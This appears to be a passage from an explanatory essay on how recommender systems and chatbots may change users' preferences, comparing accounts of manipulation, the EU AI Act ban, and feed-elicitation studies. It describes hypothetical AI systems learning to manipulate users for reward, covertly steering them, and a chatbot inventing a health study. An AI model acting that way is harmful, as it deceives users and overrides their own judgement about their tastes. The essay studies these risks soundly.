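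One reply is that meta-preferences are more stable than preferences, a claim for which Ashton and Franklin cite Richard Pettigrew. A fast-food restaurant may change what a person wants to eat now without changing their wish to be healthy, although a chronic illness might change that wish too. Psychological research reviewed in *Constructive Alignment* similarly finds that people hold identities and abstract values for longer than momentary wants. But most of this evidence comes from ordinary life, where no system is searching for ways to alter those commitments. An AI system that could get more reward by altering them would have an incentive to find the exceptions.

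George replies that preference changes are most often first-order. Carroll and colleagues report that he thinks welfare judgements remain possible even when second-order preferences also change, as long as the two levels don't change in tandem. This is a reasonable answer for accidental drift, but it is less reassuring for a system that can act only on changes its users endorse, because such a system gets more reward by changing both levels together.

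A designer could record users' meta-preferences before they encounter the system and ignore later changes. This would remove the system's incentive to alter them, but it has the same fault as rewarding a system according to a person's initial preferences. If someone signed up at 16 with firm views on what they ought to enjoy, the system might still be applying those views when they were 30, even if they had since changed their mind.

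### Why a wish about a wish should count

If second-order preferences can overrule first-order ones, third-order preferences might overrule both. Ashton and Franklin allow any number of levels, and Franklin and colleagues give an example of a third-order preference: people often resolve conflicts between their moral preferences inconsistently, but they also seem to want their ethics to be consistent. Suppose someone enjoys gossip magazines and wishes she didn't, but also resents that wish because she thinks it comes from a snobbish upbringing. It isn't obvious which level a recommender should follow, or why it should stop at that level.

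Frankfurt answered that a person can end the series of higher-order desires by identifying decisively with one of their desires, after which higher-order questions no longer arise for them. Critics object that deciding to stop asking doesn't show that the stopping point was right. Scanlon notes that in later articles Frankfurt himself asked how the higher-order elements relate to each other. This may be less of a problem for a designer than it seems, because few people have settled third-order views on their media habits, though it is not rare for people to feel ashamed of what they enjoy and angry about that shame.

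Gary Watson raised a more basic difficulty in "Free Agency" (1975). A second-order desire is still a desire, so adding one to a conflict between desires does not explain why it should prevail. Watson instead distinguished what people value, in the sense of judging it good, from what they merely want. If he is right, the gossip reader should ask whether the magazines are worth enjoying, and the order of her desires does not matter. The criticism of preferences in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which Ashton and Franklin co-wrote, is closer to Watson's view.

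Franklin and colleagues offer a partial reply. Many theories say that a person's real interests lie in the preferences they would have after calm, well-informed reflection. But the demand for calm and information is itself a meta-preference, and some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. Any attempt to find better preferences for someone therefore depends on a view about what makes preferences better, and Franklin and colleagues think it must take the person's own view into account. This gives designers a reason to consider meta-preferences, but not a reason to treat them as decisive.

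Watson's difficulty matters less if a designer uses meta-preferences only as a veto. A surgeon must respect a patient's refusal of an operation even if the patient's reasons are poor, because the refusal concerns what someone else may do to the patient. Tom's wish not to become interested in chess again could deserve the same respect, whether or not it reflects his deepest values. The difficulty still applies fully when a system uses meta-preferences as a goal and tries to turn people into what they say they want to be.

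### Wishes that come from stigma or deprivation

Some people have meta-preferences that a decent designer would hesitate to serve. For example, a gay teenager in a hostile community may wish he weren't attracted to boys. In the two-by-two table, his attraction is a guilty pleasure, and a recommender that followed his meta-preference would steer him away from anything that might lead him to accept his attraction. A recommender that helped him lose his shame would be acting against his stated wish.

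The political theorist Jon Elster examined a related problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable behind the title, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that people unintentionally adjust to fit what is available to them. The same process can affect meta-preferences. A woman whose family never let her study might dislike her own curiosity, because wanting an education she can't have is painful. *Constructive Alignment* reviews feminist and critical race scholarship that refuses to take such preferences at face value, because unequal power has shaped people's preferences about work, care and obedience.

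Colburn's account of autonomy suggests a reply for these cases. If the teenager is unaware of what produced his wish, and so can't correctly understand why he has it, the wish isn't fully autonomous and a designer may give it less weight. This seems right, but it weakens the claim that causal analysis can't identify manipulation. The designer would be judging a meta-preference by its causal history, and two people with the same meta-preference could deserve different treatment. The account must also be applied carefully, because almost everyone's ideals come partly from an upbringing they didn't choose or fully understand.

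Another reply is to ask the teenager what he thinks of the process that shaped his wish to be different. He might say that he doesn't want bullying to decide what he thinks of himself. This preference-change preference would conflict with his wish. Asking him keeps the decision with him, but it fails if he has absorbed the stigma so completely that he approves of the pressure as well.

*Constructive Alignment* takes the term meta-preference from Franklin and colleagues but uses it for constraints that designers choose, such as not increasing a user's factual errors. The paper acknowledges that comparing a person with how they would develop without intervention is not enough when their existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. Designers' constraints can protect people whose own wishes have been distorted by stigma, but they move the decision from users to designers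 and may be wrong in a particular case.

### Tastes that nobody can judge in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), considers experiences such as having a child, which people can't fully imagine beforehand and which may change what they care about. Carroll and colleagues read her as arguing that decisions that change the self in this way have no rational basis. If so, a conative preference about such a change is a poor guide. Someone who says she wants to become religious, or that she never wants to, may have no idea what being religious would be like.

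Pettigrew thinks that such choices can be rational. His theory distinguishes a person's local utility, which represents what they value at one time, from their global utility, which also gives weight to what they value at other times, and says that decisions should follow global utility. Suppose a woman's present self values acquiring a passion for opera at −1, because it would take up her weekends, and the self who had acquired it would value it at 3. If she gives these selves weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the global utility of the change is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 3 = 0.6, and she should welcome it. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the global utility is −0.2, and she shouldn't.

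The answer therefore depends on the weights, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that people can choose them without difficulty. They point out that someone who reassesses the weights at every decision may make inconsistent plans. They also question whether the weights are separate from the person's present values, since how much the original Bob cares about being a happy conspiracy theorist later may already be part of what he values now. Paul herself was not persuaded by Pettigrew's theory.

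Most recommendations aren't transformative, and a person can usually predict what it would be like to enjoy mushrooms or chess. But many small changes from a recommender can add up to a large one. A user might happily accept each of 200 steps from fitness videos to an all-consuming interest in bodybuilding, while having no informed view at the start about the person she would become. Asking her about each step would miss the overall change, and if asked about the whole path, she would face Paul's problem of judging it before she knows what it would be like.

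### People with no view on the matter

Many users have no opinion about what their preferences should be. Frankfurt called a creature that doesn't care which of its desires move it to act a "wanton", and Peeters notes in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that his examples include very young children. Adults can be similar about particular subjects. For example, someone who cares a lot about whether she smokes may never have considered whether she would like to enjoy ambient music more.

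Franklin and colleagues define preferences broadly enough to include unconscious and automatic likings, and Ashton and Franklin count a meta-preference as a preference, so a user might have a meta-preference without being able to report it. This makes it less likely that the user has no meta-preference, but harder for a designer to find out what it is. Asking may not help. *Constructive Alignment* cites decades of research in which people formed preferences on the spot, influenced by wording and by the alternatives on offer, so a user's answer about ambient music might reflect the question more than any existing wish.

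General preferences about process can fill part of the gap. A user with no view on ambient music may still object to an app that secretly tries to change her tastes, and a designer could apply that objection to every subject. The designer could also treat silence as permission for small changes that are easy to reverse, but this rule comes from a judgement about which changes are minor, not from anything the user wants.

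Young children may lack even general meta-preferences. A video app that gives a four-year-old a craving for toy advertisements doesn't go against any meta-preference the child has, but most people would still want to stop it. To justify that, they would have to appeal to the child's interests, the parents' wishes or the way the app produced the craving.

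## Tests for manipulation that do not use meta-preferences

The case of the young child and the toy advertisements suggests that a designer could sometimes recognise manipulation from a system's behaviour, methods or effects alone. If that always worked, Ashton and Franklin would be wrong to say that designers need to know people's meta-preferences.

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan, Ashton and colleagues (2023) sorted existing definitions of manipulation by four features: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They focus on manipulation that no designer intended, which a system can learn by imitating manipulative people in its training data or because manipulating users increases its reward. They describe how a researcher might measure each feature and what goes wrong when a definition relies on it, but they don't offer their own definition.

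### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Researchers can use the causal diagrams described earlier to check whether a system has an incentive to influence people. Carroll and colleagues point out that this can miss manipulation learned from the training data. For example, a language model may copy a manipulative speech from a novel even though its objective does not reward changing the reader. Carroll and colleagues still consider incentives important because they expect a large share of learned manipulation to come from them.

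Intent distinguishes systems that reliably act on an incentive from those that influence people by accident. A system has intent, in this sense, if an observer can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. This doesn't imply that the system has a mind or excuse its designers. Under Ashton's most basic definition, from 2022, a system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it.

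A long-horizon recommender may learn that showing political posts today brings more clicks next week. It could have shown other posts, and it benefits from the user's new taste for politics. It is less clear whether it can observe that taste, because it receives data only on clicks. A myopic recommender might cause the same change through the feedback loop, but it wouldn't intend it because it doesn't optimise for future clicks.

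Intent is easier to test in a simulation than on a real platform. Zachary Kenton and colleagues describe an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. An engineer could therefore use Kasirzadeh and Evans's test for exploitation, by retraining a recommender on simulated users whose tastes never change and checking whether it shows different posts. Ashton's definition instead requires access to what the system predicts and values, which is often hard to extract from a neural network. But a definition of manipulation that left out intent would be too broad. A system trying actions at random might once do something covert, harmful and well rewarded, and Carroll and colleagues think it odd to call that manipulation.

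They define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Researchers could ask users what they noticed, but users may misunderstand the software, and some agree with whatever a question suggests. A less direct measure is how well users understand the system, for example whether they can predict what it will do. This could also mislead, because someone might correctly predict that her feed will show more poker without realising that the poker is changing her tastes.

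To measure harm, Carroll and colleagues consider a definition by Jonathan Richens and colleagues, under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Applying this definition requires a judgement about what makes someone better off and a baseline, which raises the same difficulties as natural preference shifts do. Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a definition of manipulation by language models that requires the person's response to benefit the system and lists three signs of harm: bypassed rational deliberation, a faulty mental state, and repercussions for the person. They acknowledged that their definition might cover a harmless story that plays on its readers' emotions.

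Some researchers avoid judging harm by treating all intentional influence as manipulative. Carroll and colleagues object that this would condemn software that chooses the order of maths exercises to change what pupils believe, which is its purpose, and a recommender that gets someone interested in mathematics at her own request. They suggest that asking users about their meta-preferences is a promising basis for judging harm, though it wouldn't settle every dispute over values. Defining manipulation by its harm can therefore still require information about meta-preferences, which Ashton and Franklin say designers need.

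### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentional, hidden influence on someone's decisions that exploits weaknesses in how they decide. The influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand their own decision. By contrast, persuasion offers reasons and coercion removes every option but one, and the target of either usually knows what is happening.

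Deception is one form of manipulation on this account. Someone who wants his partner to clean the house might pretend that her mother is coming to visit. But a manipulator can also avoid lying and, for example, play on guilt or mention a high price first so that the next one seems low. Susser and colleagues think that a nutrition label isn't manipulative, but that placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is, because it works through a bias that customers don't notice. They add that manipulation can be justified if it does enough good.

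Researchers still use similar definitions. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface that warns people about manipulation by chatbots, defines manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from them. This definition puts more emphasis on the hidden aim. For example, a user may realise that a chatbot is trying to sell her something without knowing that it earns a commission on one brand.

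The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar don't require manipulation to be hidden. Ashton and Franklin agree, and hold that people can be manipulated even when they know about the influence and how it works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised in 2026) points out that people commonly call nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips manipulative, even though they are hard to miss. A teenager who nags for a new phone, for example, hides neither the method nor the aim. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, also argues that manipulation is sometimes overt.

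Susser and colleagues reply that such people are usually trying to hide their strategy and failing. They argue that once the target knows about an influence, it becomes one more thing to weigh in deciding, so the attempt at manipulation has failed. This is convincing where knowing about the influence weakens it. For example, a shopper who learns that a store raised its prices just before a sale can ignore the advertised discount. The argument is less convincing for cravings, since a gambler may know exactly how an app times its rewards and still be unable to stop.

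If only hidden influence can be manipulative, a platform could stop manipulating people by explaining what its feed does to them, without changing the feed. The explanation would protect users who can act on it, but might do very little for the gambler.

Carroll and colleagues think influence probably has to be covert to count as manipulation. They classify open influence as persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully assents, and as coercion if the person knows but doesn't assent. This depends on the person's attitude, so it isn't fully independent of meta-preferences. It also fits recommenders poorly. By the definition of coercion they cite elsewhere in the paper, the coercer leaves the target only one acceptable option, but a user who resents what a feed is doing to her tastes can usually close the app. If she keeps scrolling, she has been neither persuaded nor coerced in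 that sense, and she doesn't count as manipulated either, because she knows about the influence.

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, take a middle position that seems more useful to a designer. They expect manipulation to increase with covertness on average and accept covertness as a good proxy, but warn that relying on it can backfire in some cases.

Other definitions don't depend on whether the influence is hidden. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, trickery accounts define manipulation as getting someone to adopt a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or an unwarranted emotion. Pressure accounts define it as attaching a penalty to refusal, though not one severe enough to amount to coercion. A companion chatbot that invented an illness to keep a user talking would be using trickery, and one that became cold whenever the user tried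 to leave would be using pressure. Some philosophers count either as manipulation, which covers more of the familiar examples but doesn't explain what trickery and pressure have in common. Neither account requires the designer to know what the user wants her own preferences to be.

### Judging how the change came about

A process account judges a change in what someone values by how it happened, whatever the person ends up valuing. Ammann (2023) argues in *Premise one* that people's values are malleable, and in the next essay in the series that some changes of value are legitimate and others aren't. She compares two people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to concerts until he loves it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members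 love it.

Both end up with the same taste, but most people would object only to the way Elsa acquired hers. Ammann attributes the difference to how much each person determined the process and whether they could slow, stop or redirect it. Her third case is Finley, who becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender shows them many videos about it. Finley didn't seek the change, the feed served a company's commercial interests, and compulsive viewing might have made it harder to stop. But Finley had far more control than Elsa, so Ammann considers the case ambiguous. She presents self-determination as a starting point for a theory of legitimate change and expects the theory to need more work.

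A company could apply part of this test without asking what anyone wants to like. It could check whether users can turn a topic off, whether the feed then stops showing it, and whether people who try to cut down succeed. Self-determination is harder to separate from the person's attitudes. Daniel's case seems legitimate largely because he suspected that jazz was worth loving and set out to appreciate it. That is close to the other man's wish to enjoy mushrooms. If Daniel had gone to the concerts only to please a friend, his case would look more like Finley's.

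The test can also reject changes that a person would endorse. A commenter on Ammann's essay compared some changes to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. Someone might reasonably choose such a change knowing they couldn't reverse it midway. Ammann saw the appeal of this and accepted that the requirement would rule out some good changes, but she thought abandoning it would risk much worse ones.

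Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, proposes a process test that depends on the influencer instead. Influence is manipulative if it aims at a particular goal and the influencer didn't choose the means in order to reveal reasons to the target. A doctor who shows a patient an X-ray so that she can see why she needs surgery passes the test, but one who shows it because frightened patients agree more quickly fails, even though the image is accurate.

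This test can be applied to an engagement-trained recommender without knowing the user's attitudes. The recommender selects posts because they bring clicks, so its influence would count as manipulative even if the user welcomed the resulting change in taste. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that learned to give sound arguments only because raters reward them might also count as manipulative. The test could give a designer a reason to build systems differently, but it wouldn't help her decide which of an existing feed's effects to prevent.

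Process accounts often appeal to autonomy. But *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so researchers must test whether a manipulative technology reduces its users' autonomy.

### The prohibition in the EU's AI Act

European law combines a test of method with a test of harm. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025, and its prohibition has five elements:

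1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal techniques, which work beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The objective or the effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group.
4. The distortion appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
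5. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a practice must meet all of these conditions to fall under the ban, according to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* dates the guidelines to 4 February 2025 and says they aren't binding. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) described the February version as a draft, and a directory of rules on deceptive design dates the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) to 29 July.

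The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. This matters for recommenders, which may learn to manipulate without instructions. The lack of a need for human intent is easier to reconcile with the word "purposefully" if the purpose can be the system's. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* connects the word with the idea of intent described above, which would cover a systematic pattern of manipulation but not a chance effect.

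The European Commission's original proposal for the Act had a narrower ban, which covered subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable people where these could cause harm. In *Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) used cognitive psychology to argue for broader accounts of technique, vulnerability and harm. They wanted the law to account for how systems change preferences and for how software can exploit ordinary psychological differences between people. They also wanted it to count lost time and the loss of a person's right to an unmanipulated opinion as harms.

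*The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, makes much the same case in more detail. It cites a meta-analysis in which subliminal stimuli had a small, statistically insignificant effect, so a ban on subliminal techniques alone would have covered a method that barely works. It recommends that the Act regulate experiments that materially change people's behaviour without their informed consent. It also recommends audits for "sludge", its term for nudges that serve the company's interests instead of the user's.

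The final Act met the objection about subliminal techniques by adding manipulative and deceptive techniques to the ban, following amendments from the European Parliament. But it still refers to distorted behaviour, and Franklin and colleagues urged in 2023 that "behaviour" should include preferences, because each affects the other. Without that change, a feed that gave someone an unwanted taste might fall outside the ban until the taste led to a harmful decision. The ban also requires significant harm, and it is doubtful whether a few wasted hours a week would count.

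### Three cases under every test

Three invented cases show how much the tests' results differ. In each, the system gains reward by changing the user, and engineers have shown that it acts on this incentive.

A feed shows accurate workout videos to a woman who has always wanted to enjoy exercise. She doesn't know that the feed selects them to strengthen her interest in exercise. She comes to love it, and her health improves.

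Another feed notifies a man that it will try to interest him in gambling because gambling advertisements pay well. He would rather stay uninterested, but he keeps using the app for other things. Its gambling videos state the odds accurately. He grows fond of gambling and loses money he can't afford to lose.

A chatbot talks to a woman who wants to lose her taste for sugary drinks. It invents a study showing that drinking a can a day causes blindness. She believes it, the drinks start to disgust her, and her health improves.

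In the table, "yes" means that the case has the feature or counts as manipulative under that account. For Ammann's test, "yes" means that the change is illegitimate, and for Article 5(1)(a) it means that the law prohibits the change.

| Test | Exercise feed | Gambling feed | Chatbot | Needs the user's attitude? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Intent | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
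| Hidden influence, as Susser and colleagues define it | Yes, if it exploits a bias | No | Yes | No |
| Influence without permission, as Ashton and Franklin describe it | Probably not | Yes | Depends on whether she would accept being lied to | Yes |
| Trickery | No | No | Yes | No |
| Harm on balance | No | Yes | Probably not | Sometimes |
| Lack of self-determination, following Ammann | Probably not | Depends on whether he can stop | Probably | Partly |
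| Means not chosen to reveal reasons, following Klenk | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Article 5(1)(a) | No | Unclear | Probably not | No |

The tests for incentive and intent, like Klenk's, give the same answer in all three cases. A designer can use them to choose which systems to investigate, but not to distinguish the exercise feed from the gambling feed. A test that requires the influence to be hidden does distinguish them, but it classes only the exercise feed as manipulative, even though the woman wanted the taste it gave her and the man didn't want his taste for gambling. Classing the exercise feed as manipulative is defensible, since the company could easily have told her how it worked. It is harder to accept that the gambling feed wasn't manipulative, because the man's knowledge of how it worked didn't protect him.

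Under Article 5(1)(a), the exercise feed is lawful because it caused no significant harm. The chatbot is probably lawful for the same reason, although it used a deceptive technique. The gambling feed did cause harm, so whether it is lawful depends on whether openly exploiting the user's weaknesses counts as a manipulative technique, and on whether it impaired his ability to make an informed decision. The answer doesn't formally depend on whether he wanted to become a gambler. It does depend on whether he would have made the same decisions anyway, but that is a question about his behaviour.

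Most people would probably accept the exercise feed and object to the other two systems. A designer could reach the same verdicts by prohibiting any change that involves trickery or leaves the user worse off. Neither condition refers to meta-preferences, so this is a counterexample to the claim that a designer must learn users' meta-preferences to identify manipulation.

But the rule works here partly because the gambling losses are clearly bad. It would not distinguish Tom, who had given up chess, from Maya, who hoped to take it up. The chess videos tricked neither of them, and an outside observer might see no harm in a few more games. The rule would cover Tom's case if the designer counted his lost evenings as a harm, but the designer would first need to know how he wanted to spend them.

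The chatbot's user poses the opposite problem for Ashton and Franklin. She wanted the result, so her conative preference would count in the chatbot's favour. They could object that she wouldn't have permitted the method, and she might well agree. But she couldn't have approved this particular lie in advance and still believed it. A designer can forbid chatbots to invent studies without first asking each user how she feels about being deceived.

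## Learning meta-preferences and using them in the objective

To show chess videos to Maya but keep them from Tom, a designer has to find out what each wants. Ashton and Franklin suggest asking people before a recommender changes their preferences, and showing them what the software has inferred about their tastes so they can disown anything that doesn't fit.

### Consent to a change

Ashton and Franklin call their first proposal preference-change consent. If the software could predict how a recommendation would change a user's preferences, it could ask whether the user was comfortable with that change before showing the recommendation. They compare this to film classification, which warns people about a film's content before they watch. A rating often lets people avoid films that would provoke a reaction they don't want, even though it doesn't describe the film's effect on the viewer.

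A feed is harder to label than a film. One chess video hardly changes anyone, so a warning on each video would be uninformative. The change comes from hundreds of videos, so a useful request would have to cover all of them. In such a request, Tom might read that the feed would show him more chess over the next three months, and that people like him usually end up watching twice as much of it.

The designer needs a forecast to write such a request, and Tom's consent means less if the forecast is wrong. In the 2022 simulations by Carroll and colleagues, the learned model greatly underestimated the effect of the recommender that changed people's preferences the most. A user who relied on such an estimate would have agreed to a much smaller change than the one that followed.

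The software would show users what it has inferred by using examples from their own history. Ashton and Franklin imagine a recommender that has concluded that someone likes 1970s musicals. The user looks at the films behind this conclusion and says whether it fits their broader preferences. If it doesn't, the recommender treats the viewing as an anomaly rather than a drastic change in taste.

People could reject the musicals for different reasons. A visiting aunt may have chosen the films, in which case the software is wrong and should ignore them. Or the user may love musicals and wish he didn't. If the software ignored the films in that case, it would be wrong about what he enjoys and have no record of what he would like to enjoy. The screen therefore needs separate buttons for "this isn't me" and "this is me, but I'd rather it weren't".

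### What to ask

Small differences in wording determine whether an answer concerns a preference or a meta-preference. The invented questions below are all about chess.

| Question | What the answer measures |
|---|---|
| How much did you enjoy this video? | Preference |
| Do you want to see videos like this in your feed? | Considered preference |
| Are you glad that you enjoy chess? | Meta-preference |
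| Would you like to be keener on chess a year from now? | Conative preference |
| May the feed try to interest you in chess by showing you more of it? | Preference-change preference |

A considered preference is what people say they want when they stop to think, rather than what they click on. It is still a preference about the videos, not about the person's own tastes. Tom might not want chess in his feed because the videos are badly made, because he is busy this week, or because he doesn't want to care about chess again. The designer can learn which changes to his tastes Tom would welcome only from the last reason.

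Some wishes about one's own character are temporary. Ashton and Franklin mention the psychologist Brian Little, who often gives the example of an introverted professor acting like an extravert to teach well. Similarly, a student might want to find statistics absorbing until her exams are over. Anyone who asks people what tastes they want in future should therefore also ask how long the answer should apply.

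*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) reports that people sometimes answer an interviewer's questions about things they don't feel strongly about, which can lead a system to give those answers too much weight. It also reports that people often form their preferences during the conversation. It recommends giving them examples and contrasts to react to, accepting answers they are unsure of, and letting them revise earlier ones.

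People may give more stable answers in a longer conversation. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a language model to guide people through a dialogue about how an AI agent should act. It cites consumer research in which people who had to reflect on trade-offs stated more stable preferences. These dialogues elicit considered preferences about the agent, but a designer could use the same method to ask people about their own tastes.

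The interviewer can also influence the answer through the wording of the question. *Constructive Alignment* reviews classic experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment more when its description gave the survival rate instead of the equivalent death rate. An offer to "discover a passion for chess" would probably win more consent than a warning about "spending more of your evenings on chess", although both could describe the same forecast. A system that gets more engagement when people consent should therefore not write the question or conduct the interview.

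### Feeds built from what people say they want

Researchers have compared feeds ranked by engagement with feeds ranked by what users say they want, though mostly by measuring considered preferences. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

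The algorithm selected more emotional tweets than the chronological feed did, and more tweets hostile to the other political side. Participants did not prefer the political tweets it selected. When Milli and colleagues instead ranked the collected tweets by participants' answers, the resulting feed was less angry, partisan and hostile, but it may also have contained more opinions that participants already shared.

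Considered preferences are an imperfect guide to which changes people want. Someone who finds opposing views tiresome but wishes she were more open to them might say she doesn't want to see such tweets. A feed ranked by her answers would then remove the tweets that could help her change. Milli and colleagues built this ranking only for analysis, so nobody used it long enough to show how it would affect their preferences.

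*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) asked young adults to curate their own news feeds. The feeds they made were less similar to an engagement-maximising feed than random feeds were. Participants saw a similar amount of content from across the political divide, which is some reassurance about echo chambers. But they had said they wanted politically diverse perspectives, so even their deliberate choices may not have fully satisfied this more general preference.

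Asking about values gets closer to what people care about in the long run. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), users chose which values they wanted their feeds to express, and the resulting order was uncorrelated with the engagement ranking. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values of 715 American X users with the values expressed in their feeds. The correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 for the values the algorithm amplified. A person's stated values still aren't meta-preferences, because someone can value tradition and wish they didn't.

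Epstein and colleagues suggest that the algorithm may be learning from the wrong behaviour. The values in posts that people reposted correlated with their own values at 0.41 for Democrats and 0.28 for Republicans. For replies, the correlations were −0.07 and 0.06, probably because people often reply to argue. X reportedly gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted favourite. Reducing that weight might bring the feed closer to users' values without asking them anything. The evidence is thin, however, as it comes from 961 actions by 149 people.

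*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) is the study that comes closest to measuring meta-preferences. It defines an ideal preference as one that a person wants to hold, which is a meta-preference in Ashton and Franklin's sense. The researchers asked 898 people how much they "actually" and "ideally" wanted to read various news articles, then trained models to predict both answers from each person's reactions to other articles.

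In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 posts, and each received an article recommendation based on their predicted actual preferences, their predicted ideal preferences, or chance. They could choose the recommended article or a random one, but everyone then had to read the recommended article. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal recommendations differed. All ratings are on a seven-point scale.

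| | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People who got the ideal recommendation also said they would pay about 19% more for the service. A company might therefore make up for some of the lost clicks through loyalty or subscriptions, but the participants only stated their intentions after reading one article.

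The word "ideally" is less precise than the definition of a meta-preference. Someone might "ideally" want to read about pensions because she wishes she found them interesting, or because she would read about them if she had more time. Only the first reason reflects a meta-preference. Khambatta and colleagues also didn't ask whether people would welcome a feed that moved their actual preferences towards their ideal ones, and a single article could hardly do that. But the models could estimate such ideals for new users without questioning each of them.

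### Limits that designers set

Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran presented *Constructive Alignment* at a workshop in January 2026. Their model comes from control theory, so it treats the person as part of what the system's actions affect.

At each step t, the model contains the state of the world x_t and the person's preferences θ_t and beliefs b_t. The system takes an action a_t within an interaction structure m_t, which covers how it presents information, frames options and asks questions. The next state of the world and the person's next preferences and beliefs depend on all five. Kanwal and Tran separate the actions from the interaction structure because training determines the actions, while designers and institutions determine the structure. The preferences have four layers: momentary wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values.

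The system can't observe θ_t or b_t and has to infer them. It tries to maximise its estimate of the person's well-being over the whole period, but only with policies that satisfy five conditions, which Kanwal and Tran call meta-preferences:

1. Inner coherence limits the total conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, such as a craving that keeps undermining a commitment.
2. Reflective endorsement limits how much the person would object when looking back from the final step.
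3. Bounded influence limits how far the person's preferences may depart from a baseline.
4. Epistemic integrity requires that, on average, the system doesn't increase factual errors in beliefs that shape the person's preferences.
5. Empowerment under uncertainty requires the system to keep more of the person's options open when it is less sure what they want.

For bounded influence, the designer chooses a baseline policy π₀, such as minimal intervention or, for a tutoring system, a human tutor. The gap at step t is the distance d between the person's average preferences under the system's policy π and under the baseline:

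Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

The designer also sets a cumulative budget B and a per-step limit δ_max. The policy must satisfy

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step.

Suppose the baseline would leave someone's interest in chess at 0.2, and a feed raises it to 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 over four steps. The gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 add up to 1.0. If the budget B is 1.0, they use all of it, and the person's interest would have to be back at 0.2 by the fifth step. The sum counts a lasting change again at every step, so over a long period the system can't let even a welcome new interest last. It could stay within the budget by undoing the change, like the agent that put the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt.

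Kanwal and Tran intend the per-step limit to control the speed of change, but it doesn't, because Δ(t) measures the distance from the baseline, not the movement since the previous step. A sudden jump from 0.2 to 0.6 satisfies a per-step limit of 0.4 just as the gradual rise does. A designer could limit speed by capping how much this distance grows between steps. A cap of 0.1, for example, would allow the gradual rise and block the jump.

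Comparing averages can also hide large changes. Suppose political views run from −1 to 1, and the baseline would leave a user at 0. A policy that is equally likely to move the user to −0.8 or 0.8 produces an average of 0, so the measured gap is zero even though the user is certain to end up near an extreme. Averaging the distance from the baseline over the possible outcomes would give 0.8.

Kanwal and Tran chose the five conditions themselves rather than eliciting them from users. They call the conditions normative choices that are "not uniquely correct", and leave others to choose the limits, the distance measure and the baseline. They report no experiments or simulations, so it is still unknown whether a system could satisfy all five conditions and remain useful.

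A designer could combine these limits with users' own answers. Tom's limit for chess could be 0 and Maya's 0.6, with an overall ceiling that neither could raise. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that chatbots should similarly learn individual preferences within safety constraints that apply to everyone.

### Scoring the change itself

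Users' answers could instead become part of the reward. Carroll and colleagues left open how reward functions might score changes from one cognitive state to another. One way is to add a term C to the value of a policy as judged from state θ:

E_π[Σ (R(θ, t) + C(θ; θ_t, a_t, θ_{t+1}))]

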